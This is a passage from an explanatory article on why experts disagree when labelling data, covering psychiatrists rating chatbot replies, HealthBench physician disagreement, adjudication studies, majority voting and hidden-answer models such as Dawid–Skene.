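The account of psychiatrist C as the strictest of the three also conflicts with the paper's harm scales. Jafari and colleagues treat high scores on the two harm factors as meaning more harm, and infer from C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that C found the replies the most dangerous. But in the paper's appendix, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", and a 5 for likelihood means that the reply has no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions on screen as they rated. So C saw the least harm in the replies and B saw the most, while C was the strictest on boundaries and empathy. C's standards may still be coherent, but they don't show a generally severe view of AI.

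The harm averages are also close to the top of the scale, which suggests that few of the replies were dangerous. The ICC was bound to be low when the replies varied so little in harm. Adding some deliberately harmful replies would probably have raised it, even if the psychiatrists had rated the original replies the same way.

The psychiatrists disagreed about as much over hallucinations and delusions as over suicide and self-harm, which the paper's abstract ranks as the most disputed topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement on each topic as the average distance of the ratings from the psychiatrists' mean, so ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would score 0.67. The scores were 0.602 for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal ideation, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.564 for those that risked colluding with delusions. ADHD scored lowest, at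 0.461. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant, but the order among the top four means little. Suicide and self-harm did, however, account for seven of the ten most disputed replies.

Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have repeated their own ratings. Each standard also came from only one psychiatrist, so the differences between standards could reflect schools of thought or personal habits. The interviews took place after the ratings, and the psychiatrists may have given tidy reasons for choices they made quickly. The severity and likelihood scores correlated at 0.914, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries at 0.901, so some ratings may reflect an overall impression of the reply more than a separate judgement on each factor.

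### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

A much larger dataset seems to give the opposite result. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether a reply met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses these judgements to look for the sources of disagreement. Each of the 29,511 cases pairs a model's reply with one of 34 criteria. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

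The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their actual agreement rate of 77.5% is close to MT-Bench's 81%, but correcting for chance gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, about the same as in the mostly good batch.

To interpret such splits, Borgohain and Mariathas turn to *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, which divides noise in professional judgement into three kinds:

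- Level noise is the difference between judges' averages. One doctor fails more replies than another across the board.
- Pattern noise is a judge's particular reaction to certain cases. A doctor may be harsher than her colleagues on advice about medication and more relaxed about tone.
- Occasion noise is inconsistency within one judge. The same doctor fails a reply on Monday and passes it on Friday.

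When the three vary independently, their variances add up to the total:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pattern}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

If two judges are supposed to apply the same law, a stable difference between them is a fault. Psychiatrist C's preference for disclaimers is also stable, but a team may decide that it is a legitimate standard. Measuring the variance doesn't show whether a stable difference is a fault or a legitimate standard.

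Borgohain and Mariathas scored "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then divided the variance of these labels by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4%, so there was little level noise (some physicians being stricter overall than others). Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither the physician nor the criterion explained the remaining 81.8%.

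They treat this residual as pattern noise and occasion noise combined, which overstates the noise because their model has no term for the individual case. If one reply tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, and both physicians mark the replies accordingly, that difference also ends up in the residual. The rate of splits gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is due to disagreement. When two graders split, the variance between their labels is 0.5, and when they agree it is zero. With 22.5% of cases split, the average is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore still makes up around 60% of the variation in the labels.

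The most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, groups of physicians had tagged some of the questions put to the models by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders split |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible: missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Irreducible only: medicine has no clear answer | 2,376 | 13.4% |
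| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Reducible uncertainty multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. Ambiguity need not divide doctors, because they can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good reply should admit it.

Even so, the tags explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Physicians agreed on 72% of the cases where information was missing and split on 13% of the cases with no tagged uncertainty. Each tag also applies to a whole question, while a split concerns one criterion for one reply. The comparison doesn't prove that missing information causes the splits, because nobody supplied the missing facts and checked whether the same physicians then agreed. Questions with missing information may also come with criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the reply asks for the right details.

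For medical questions like these, a team can't reliably predict which cases will split experts, so it has to ask several experts about each case instead of only the likely splits. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict splits from features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that split experts and one that didn't, their model picked out the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Methods that analysed the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

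### How both studies can be right

The psychiatrists appear to hold different personal standards, while in HealthBench the choice of physician hardly affects the grading. Part of this conflict is only terminological, because the two papers use "ICC" for different quantities. Borgohain and Mariathas use it for the share of variance due to the physician, so their 2.4% indicates consistency, whereas Jafari and colleagues use it for the share due to the replies, so their 8.7% on boundaries indicates poor agreement.

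The tasks also differ. On a broad scale such as "empathy and validation", each psychiatrist has to decide what counts as good. With a HealthBench criterion, the rater checks whether a reply did one stated thing, so the criterion supplies much of the standard. But raters still need personal judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria, and the models labelled about 70% of them normative, meaning that they call for a value judgement.

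The number of raters also affects how much one unusual standard can change the overall result. C supplied a third of all the ratings in the psychiatrists' study, so C's unusual standard had a large effect. A physician with an equally unusual view would supply a small fraction of the HealthBench labels and barely change the overall figure.

Personal standards may still be present in HealthBench, because the 2.4% measures only general strictness. C gave lower marks than the other two on some factors and higher marks on harm, and such differences can cancel out in an average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to read each criterion differently, the share of variance due to the criterion fell by half. That suggests individual readings account for about 8% of the variance, roughly three times as much as general strictness.

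Missing information may also explain some of the disagreement in the psychiatrists' study. Psychiatrist B said that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and that a colleague might imagine a different person. If A pictures a lonely adult and C pictures a fifteen-year-old with no one to turn to, they can rate the same reply differently even if they share the same standards. Jafari and colleagues could not separate this effect from a difference in values because they never told the psychiatrists who the user was.

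### Finding the cause of a disagreement

To learn why its experts disagree, a team can change one thing at a time. It should first have them judge the same items again, then supply missing context, ask for their reasons, let them discuss the items, and see what disagreement remains. Discussion comes late because experts who have discussed an item can no longer judge it independently.

The team gives each expert some old items again, mixed in with new ones, after enough time for the expert to have forgotten the first answers. In a 2017 study by Jackson and colleagues, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 49 pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancer. Different pathologists agreed with each other on atypia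 43% of the time. Pathologists who change their own diagnosis in nearly half of such cases can't be said to hold rival views about them.

Experts can be consistent when they repeat a task. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course for 751 pathologists on measuring a protein in lung tumours. When asked whether at least 1% of the tumour cells carried the protein, they gave the same answer on consecutive days for 95.9% of samples (kappa 0.87). With the cut-off at 50%, they repeated their answer for 91.4% (kappa 0.83). The task was well defined and they had just been trained, but some of them may have remembered their answers from the day before.

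Comparing how often experts agree with themselves and with each other can help identify why they disagree. If both rates are low, much of the disagreement is occasion noise. If two psychiatrists each repeat 28 of 30 answers but match each other on only 18, their difference is stable and needs another explanation. HealthBench has no repeated items, so Borgohain and Mariathas can only guess that occasion noise makes up 20–40% of the residual.

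To test whether missing context is causing a disagreement, a team can ask each expert which fact would change their answer. Suppose a user writes that he has stopped taking his tablets, and two doctors disagree on whether the chatbot's calm reply is safe. One assumed the tablets were antihistamines for hay fever, and the other assumed they were lithium. The team adds the missing fact to the question and asks both doctors again, along with some other disputed questions left unchanged. If agreement rises only on the questions with added facts, the experts had disagreed because they assumed different facts.

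Each expert privately writes down why they chose their answer, and gives any factual estimate separately from their recommendation. This can show that two experts understand an instruction differently, as A and C may have done with the boundaries scale. Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and asking whether a clearer task would remove the disagreements or whether the task depends on personal judgement. They expect a single correct label for a task like counting words, some reasonable disagreement about an ambiguous image, and lasting disagreement about whether a sentence is sexist.

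Clearer instructions can lead coders to agree on answers that few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wrote very detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their coders applied the rules consistently and agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) tested how much disagreement discussion can settle. Working in panels of three, 36 sleep technologists assigned each 30-second stretch of 12 overnight sleep recordings to one of five stages, such as waking or REM sleep. The panels disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 stretches. They then reviewed the disputed stretches online over three rounds, one person per round. To support their answers,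 they had to cite a rule from the professional guidelines and mark how far the evidence met it.

After the third round 1,667 stretches were still in dispute, which is 37% of the original disagreements. Some causes of disagreement faded with discussion and others didn't. Technologists who had set the signal size differently on their screens were more likely to disagree at first, but no more likely to stay divided. Panels with a mixture of long and short experience disagreed more often and also settled less often. The strongest sign of a lasting dispute was disagreement over whether a basic feature, such as slow brain waves, was present at all. (This is partly circular, since a technologist who still disagreed would naturally cite different features.)

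Experts who agree after discussion can still be wrong, and Schaekermann and colleagues had no independent test of which sleep stage the person was in. In their early face-to-face trials, dominant panel members and those with a reputation for expertise swayed the others, so the online version hid everyone's identity. A team that lets its experts confer should do the same where it can.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help their psychiatrists agree. They argue that discussion assumes a correct answer exists and would require one expert to give up a clinical philosophy. They may be right about the disclaimers, but they didn't have the psychiatrists discuss the disputed ratings. The psychiatrists' 90 minutes of discussion came before the ratings and dealt with practice examples, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements would have remained after talking them through.

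A record of the discussion is also useful to other people. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020) describes an experiment with ten non-specialist eye care professionals. Those who read the experts' discussions of difficult cases understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who only learned which of their own labels were wrong.

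**Look at what remains.** Each outcome points to a different response:

| What the team finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Experts often change their own answers on repeated items | Occasion noise | Treat as noise |
| One expert marks lower by a steady amount but ranks items the same way | Level noise, or a stricter standard | Ask for reasons; treat as noise only if the expert has no objection to being rescaled |
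| Answers converge once the experts have the same facts or instructions | An incomplete question or unclear scale | Rewrite the item and label it again |
| Stable disagreement about a fact, such as whether a shadow is cancer | Fallible attempts at one correct answer | Use a hidden-answer model, and check against later outcomes where they exist |
| Stable disagreement among experts who accept the same facts | Different standards or priorities | Record the distribution of judgements and the reasons |

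Suppose a hospital has two clinicians grade 200 chatbot replies, and they disagree on 40. When they see the replies again, at least one clinician changes their grade on 10 of the 40, and the two now agree on those. The team resolves another 12 by adding the patient's age or medication, and 7 by splitting an ambiguous scale in two. The clinicians discuss the remaining 11 and settle 4. Of the last 7 disagreements, 3 are about how likely a drug interaction is, and 4 are about whether a reply should push a reluctant patient towards hospital. The clinicians initially agreed on 80% of the replies, and only those last 4 require a decision about whose priorities the system should follow.

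Some disagreements have more than one cause. A clinician may be unsure how likely an interaction is and also unusually worried about missing one. More evidence will then narrow the disagreement without ending it.

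## Treating disagreement as noise

A team that treats disagreement as noise assumes that its experts all aim at the same answer and sometimes miss it. If $\theta_i$ is the correct rating of item $i$ and $x_{ij}$ is the rating that expert $j$ gives it, then

$$x_{ij} = \theta_i + e_{ij}$$

where the errors $e_{ij}$ average out to zero, and one expert's error tells you nothing about another's.

Suppose a shadow on a scan is 20 mm wide and radiologists measure it with a typical error (standard deviation) of 4 mm. The mean of $k$ independent readings has a typical error of $4/\sqrt{k}$ mm, so four readings reduce it to 2 mm and sixteen to 1 mm. But if the viewing software adds 3 mm to every measurement, sixteen readings will average about 23 mm, and more readings will only bring the average closer to 23 mm.

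In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski retells a well-known success of averaging, a competition to guess the weight of an ox that Francis Galton reported on in 1907. The mean of the hundreds of guesses was 1,197 lb, and the ox weighed 1,198 lb. Everyone was estimating the same quantity, and weighing the ox showed how close they were.

### Better instructions and training

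A team should reduce errors before combining answers. Kraus and Kroll recommend one or more practice rounds, with a researcher available to answer questions. They also advise keeping tasks short or splitting them into small chunks, because tired people make more mistakes.

Training can produce high agreement when a scale covers things that raters can observe. *ADAPTS* (2026) evaluates an AI system that rates recorded psychiatric interviews. The study's human raters trained on the Hamilton protocols, a standard way to interview patients and score their symptoms, until their agreement reached an ICC of at least 0.8. They then met weekly to calibrate further, because a clinician's scoring can drift with habit or fatigue.

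The psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies had only 90 minutes of training, and they agreed far less than the raters in *ADAPTS*. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* acknowledges that more training might have improved their surface consistency. But the comparison with *ADAPTS* doesn't prove that too little training caused the disagreement, because the tasks were different. A Hamilton rater scores a patient's symptoms, while the psychiatrists had to judge how a chatbot should behave, and practice may not resolve disagreements about that.

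### Adding raters and averaging

If the errors are independent, averaging $k$ raters leaves the real differences between items alone and divides the error variance by $k$. The ICC of a single rater, $\rho$, therefore determines the reliability of the mean:

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The psychiatrists' ICC was 0.269 when the researchers pooled all eight factors, so the mean of three has a reliability of $3(0.269)/(1+2(0.269))$, or 0.525. Solving for $k$ gives the number of raters needed to reach 0.75, which researchers often call excellent:

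| Factor | One rater | Mean of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 9 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

The pooled figure probably overstates agreement. It is higher than the ICC of six of the eight factors, most likely because pooling also counts differences between factors as real differences between items. The estimate of 32 raters is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the boundaries ICC implies a range of 22 to 56 raters, and even that range is extrapolated from three people.

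Averaging works much better when raters already roughly agree. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored day by day how far chatbots had come in recognising a user's delusions. The ICC was 0.820 for a single rater and 0.948 for the mean of four, as the formula predicts. One rater was more severe, averaging 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21 for the others. Taking the median instead of the mean largely removed the effect of this difference, since scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2 have a median of 2.

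A mean rating is reliable if another panel of the same size, drawn from the same population, would roughly reproduce it, but a reliable mean can still represent nobody's standard. Suppose 32 psychiatrists rate a reply that refers the user to a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. Sixteen agree with psychiatrist A that the reply is good and give it a 4, and sixteen agree with C that it is unacceptable and give it a 2. The mean is 3, and another 32 psychiatrists would probably produce a mean close to 3. A model trained on that mean learns that the reply is mediocre, which neither group believes. The mean also depends on who is recruited. With 24 psychiatrists like A and eight like C, it would have been 3.5.

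### Majority votes

When experts choose between categories, a team usually takes the majority vote. The mathematical case for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of $n$ voters (an odd number) is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five voters are each right 70% of the time, there is a 30.9% chance that exactly three are right, a 36.0% chance that exactly four are, and a 16.8% chance that all five are. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

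Under the same formula, majority voting is less accurate than a single expert when the experts are usually wrong. If each of five experts is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time, and with 25 experts this falls to about 15%.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions, which are that voters must be equally competent, independent and right more often than wrong, and that each must pick exactly one of two options. Real labelling projects often break the last condition. Kucharski describes a dataset of Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each chose a different tag or combination of tags, including "gratitude" and "excitement and joy". The project kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, so the official answer became "approval", which only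 two of the five had picked.

### What shared training does to the vote

Radiologists who learned from the same textbook cases tend to miss the same things. Suppose four scans in five are ordinary, and each radiologist reads them correctly 80% of the time. The rest show a rare tumour that their training taught them to mistake for scar tissue, and each radiologist reads those correctly only 30% of the time. Each radiologist is then right 70% of the time overall, just like the five voters above. But a majority of five radiologists is right on 94.2% of the ordinary scans and 16.3% of the rare ones, which makes 78.6% overall, compared with 83.7% for the five voters.

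Adding more radiologists hardly helps: the majority's accuracy peaks at about 80.7% with 13 of them, then falls back towards 80%, because a large panel gets nearly all the ordinary scans right and nearly all the rare ones wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly.

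The cost of correlated errors also shows in the variance of the vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between two voters' being right:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The last factor is 1 when voters are independent. A correlated panel's vote share therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent panel with $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ members. *Odds Law* gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are equivalent to about ten independent voters. In the radiology example the correlation is about 0.19, so the five radiologists are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones, and even a very large panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about five.

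A majority vote can still help when errors overlap. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers, all built on the same AI model, to identify who was speaking at city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were errors that neither of the others made. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

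Agreement between experts doesn't show how much their errors overlap. Two radiologists who both mistake a rare tumour for scar tissue agree, which raises their kappa and ICC. The Spearman–Brown formula would count their shared mistake as a real difference between scans.

To measure the overlap, a team needs some items with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used 1,000 labelled items to estimate how often each of nine LLM judges made each kind of mistake. It then simulated judges who made those mistakes independently, allowing for some items being harder than others, and compared the simulated majority with the real one. The nine judges supplied about as much evidence as two independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also compares LLM judges' votes with trusted labels, and shows that adding judges with positively correlated errors yields only a limited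 amount of independent evidence. A hospital could run the same check on its radiologists, using a few hundred scans for which biopsies have since settled the diagnosis.

### Adjudicating what remains

The experts will still disagree on some items. The team can ask a senior expert to rule on these, or have the original experts talk until they agree.

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared discussion with majority voting as ways to resolve disagreement about diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade the condition on a five-step scale from photographs of the eye. Three retina specialists graded the photographs independently, then reviewed every image on which they had disagreed, partly online and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus.

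After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 of 1,813 images showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these cases, and their majority vote had caught 88.1%. They identified the other 25 only in the discussions. In 22 of the 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy, so only the outvoted specialist had noticed any sign of it.

Many of the errors in this study fit the idea of noise well. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A specialist who reviewed these attributed 36% of the differences to missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved image artefacts, which often come from dust or flaws on the lens.

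But the specialists also discovered that they drew the lines between grades in different places. They settled many disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions, which all three later said were more exact than everyday practice requires. In those cases the discussion created a new common standard.

The 88.1% also needs some caution, because Krause and colleagues measured it against the same three specialists' later opinion, not an independent test for the disease. The specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so an error that all three made would have stayed in the answer key.

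The stricter key made progress easier to see. Krause and colleagues scored an older model and their new one by the chance that the model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus. Consensus grading is expensive, so the team used it for only 3,737 development images, equal to 0.22% of the training set. They credit this small set with much of the new model's improvement, but they also changed the training data, the image resolution and the model's design, so the set's contribution is unclear.

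Newer projects still use adjudication. In *ADAPTS*, a senior clinician with 13 years of experience in reviewing ratings re-rated the cases with large discrepancies, without seeing the earlier scores. The AI system's ratings differed from the senior clinician's by a total of 22 points, and the original clinicians' ratings by 26. A single adjudicator is cheaper than a panel, but that person's standard then determines which answers count as correct. If psychiatrist C adjudicated the boundaries ratings, nearly every reply would get a 2, whereas most would pass if psychiatrist A did.

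### When a new panel gives new labels

A majority label can depend on who happened to be asked. Mitchell Gordon, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the technology news site VentureBeat by email that "something like 40%" of the labels in a popular dataset of comments, each labelled as toxic or not, flipped when he and a colleague simulated collecting them again from other randomly chosen annotators. He didn't name the dataset.

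Condorcet's formula shows how this can happen. If 60% of all potential annotators consider a comment toxic, a random panel of five will label it toxic by majority vote 68.3% of the time. Two such panels will disagree 43.3% of the time.

| Annotators who consider the comment toxic | Panel of five labels it toxic | A second panel reverses the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 43.3% |
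| 70% | 83.7% | 27.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 1.7% |

A flip rate of 40% across a whole dataset would therefore require most of its comments to be close to evenly split. On yes-or-no questions, two panels of five can't disagree more often, on average, than two single annotators do. Two annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time on the 107,620 comments used in a later project, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), so the 40% must come from a more disputed dataset or the more disputed part of one.

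Larger panels make the label more stable. With 25 annotators instead of five, the reversal rate for the 60% comment drops from 43% to about 26%. With several hundred, it would be close to zero, but 40% of people would still think the label is wrong.

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of such disagreement is noise, using annotators who had knowingly or unknowingly labelled the same comment twice. If an annotator departs from their own usual answer with probability $f$, their two labels will differ with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$. On comments where 55–60% of the labels were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies that $f$ is about 18%.

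Gordon and colleagues then removed the estimated noise and scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label. They compared it with the individual annotators because it would get a perfect score against a normal answer key.

| Task and measure | With the noise left in | With the noise removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photos (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Choosing the meaning of a word (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |
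| Rating adult content (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Judging the credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Spotting toxic comments (ROC AUC; perfect is 1) | 0.697 | 0.734 |

For objects and word meanings, the majority label is a good summary of what people think. For toxic comments, removing the noise closes only about an eighth of the gap to a perfect score, so most of the disagreement came from people who stood by their answers. The annotators were mostly crowd workers, and experts may be more consistent. The estimates for objects, word meanings and credibility are weaker because those datasets had no repeated labels, so the noise had to be inferred from patterns across annotators.

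### The case for removing noise

The best argument for treating disagreement as noise is that a lot of it is error, and that error hurts people. A tired clinician types 4 when she means 2. A specialist overlooks a microaneurysm that he would have recognised at once if someone had pointed to it. Nobody benefits from preserving either answer as a legitimate perspective.

Noise also means that similar cases get different treatment. In the retinopathy study, one specialist caught 82% of moderate cases and another caught 74%, so two patients with the same moderate retinopathy would have different chances of treatment depending on which specialist they saw. The patient who saw the second specialist couldn't object to the rule that specialist followed, because both specialists were trying to follow the same one.

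A team that wants to keep legitimate differences should also remove noise, or it will record mistakes as opinions. This could easily happen with the toxicity data, where annotators sometimes contradicted themselves. An "18% minority" on a comment might consist entirely of people who would have answered differently on another day.

### Signs that the treatment is failing

If two experts' errors centre on the same answer, each should give the higher score about equally often. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, psychiatrist A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. More ratings from the same two people will make that difference more certain but not smaller. A stable difference can still be harmless, as it was with the severe rater in the delusions study.

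Another warning sign is a set of ratings with two peaks. If twenty experts agree that a reply deserves a 3 but rate it with some error, they will mostly give 3s, with some 2s and 4s. If ten give a 2 and ten give a 4, the mean is still 3, but nobody chose it. The median is also unreliable here, because it moves from 3 to 2 or 4 if one expert switches to the other rating. With only three raters per item, a team won't see two peaks on any single reply, so it should compare pairs of raters across many replies, as the researchers did with A and C on boundaries.

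Disputes that persist after discussion are also evidence that disagreement is not just noise. The sleep technologists, for example, never settled more than a third of their disputes. The retina specialists settled all of theirs, but their procedure required consensus and gave them no way to record that they still disagreed. A team that uses adjudication should therefore let its experts end a discussion without agreeing, and count how often they do.

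## Estimating a hidden correct answer

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. If each question has a correct answer and some experts find it more often than others, a team would do better to give those experts more weight. But to score the experts, the team needs an answer key that only the experts can produce. A hidden-answer model avoids this problem by estimating the key and the experts' accuracies together, using only the experts' answers.

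### When one expert outweighs two

The calculation is easiest to follow when the accuracies are known. Suppose three radiologists judge whether a scan shows cancer. One, who is right 90% of the time, says "yes". The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say "no". Before anyone looked at the scan, cancer and no cancer were equally likely.

If the correct answer is "yes", the probability of getting these three responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Bayes' theorem then gives

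$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.144}{0.5 \times 0.144 + 0.5 \times 0.036} = 0.8$$

so the minority answer wins. In effect, an expert who is right with probability $p$ has a vote of weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for the strong radiologist and 0.41 for each of the others. It would take six of the weaker radiologists to outvote the strong one.

The estimate also depends on the prior. If only one scan in ten shows cancer, the probability of "yes" given the same three responses is 0.31, so "no" becomes the more likely answer.

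### The Dawid–Skene model

In practice nobody knows the accuracies in advance. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate them for entries in patient records, even when the true entry is unavailable. Their model has a prior, a set of error tables and an assumption about independence.

The prior, $\pi_c$, is the share of items whose correct answer is $c$. The error table for expert $j$ lists the probabilities $e_j(k \mid c)$ that the expert answers $k$ when the correct answer is $c$. One radiologist's table might look like this:

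| Correct answer | She says "cancer" | She says "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 60% | 40% |
| Harmless | 2% | 98% |

A single accuracy figure would not show how cautious she is. She is 30 times as likely to say "cancer" when there is cancer as when there isn't, so that answer is strong evidence. Her answer "harmless" is much weaker evidence, because she is only about 2.5 times as likely to give it for a harmless shadow as for a cancer.

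The model also assumes that, once the correct answer is fixed, the experts make their errors independently. This allows the probabilities to be multiplied, as in the example with three radiologists.

The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It needs a rough key to start from, and the share of votes for each answer will do. The E-step takes the current prior and error tables and works out the probability that the correct answer to item $i$ is $c$, given the answers $x_{ij}$:

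$$T_{ic} = \frac{\pi_c \prod_j e_j(x_{ij} \mid c)}{\sum_d \pi_d \prod_j e_j(x_{ij} \mid d)}$$

The M-step treats these probabilities as a provisional key and marks the experts against it. With $M$ items,

$$\pi_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i T_{ic}, \qquad e_j(k \mid c) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}=k} T_{ic}}{\sum_i T_{ic}}$$

Suppose the probabilities of cancer across 200 scans add up to 40, and the scans that a radiologist called "cancer" account for 34 of the 40. Her new hit rate is 34/40, or 85%. The next E-step uses that figure to revise the key, and the algorithm repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

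Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". No round makes the recorded answers less probable under the model. The algorithm can still stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so it is sensible to run it from several starting points.

### What the answers alone can determine

It may seem odd that accuracy can be worked out without a key, but patterns of agreement contain a lot of information. In the long run, the radiologist who is right 90% of the time will agree with each of her weaker colleagues on 58% of scans, and the two of them will agree with each other on 52%. Rescaled as for kappa, with chance agreement at 50%, these figures become 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If the three make their errors independently, each figure is the product of two radiologists' skills, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is never wrong. The strong radiologist's skill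 is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8$$

which means that she is right 90% of the time.

The method needs a lot of data when some experts are weak. With only 100 scans, the 52% could easily come out at 48%, which would put a negative number under the formula's square root.

Estimating a hidden correct answer also requires at least three experts. If two clinicians agree on 80% of a chatbot's replies, each might be right about 89% of the time, or one might always be right and the other right 80% of the time. Their answers fit both explanations equally well.

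*Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) counts the unknowns in the general case for yes-or-no questions: the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", and each expert's hit rate (how often they say "yes" when that is correct) and false alarm rate (how often they say "yes" when it isn't). Two experts can produce four patterns of answers, but only three of the pattern frequencies are free to vary, because the four must add up to 100%.

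| Experts | Unknowns ($2N+1$) | Free frequencies ($2^N-1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Data from three experts are usually enough to solve for the unknowns, provided none of the experts is simply guessing. But the solution uses all seven frequencies, leaving none to test the model. With four experts, six frequencies remain for that test.

No number of experts or answers is enough to show whether the estimated key is correct or completely reversed. The model predicts exactly the same responses if every answer in the key is reversed and the three radiologists' accuracies change from 90%, 60% and 60% to 10%, 40% and 40%. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the version in which most experts say "yes" more often when "yes" is correct than when "no" is correct.

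That choice assumes most experts do better than chance, which the data cannot confirm. On a subject where most experts are usually wrong, the model would reverse the answer key and rank the worst expert as the best.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face the same problem when they study a culture they don't know. The people they interview give different answers, and the anthropologists can't tell who is well informed. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed a hidden-answer model for this situation in *Culture as Consensus*. The approach is now known as cultural consensus theory.

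Each person $i$ has a competence $D_i$, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Anyone who doesn't know guesses among the $L$ options. Two people then give the same answer with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{L}$$

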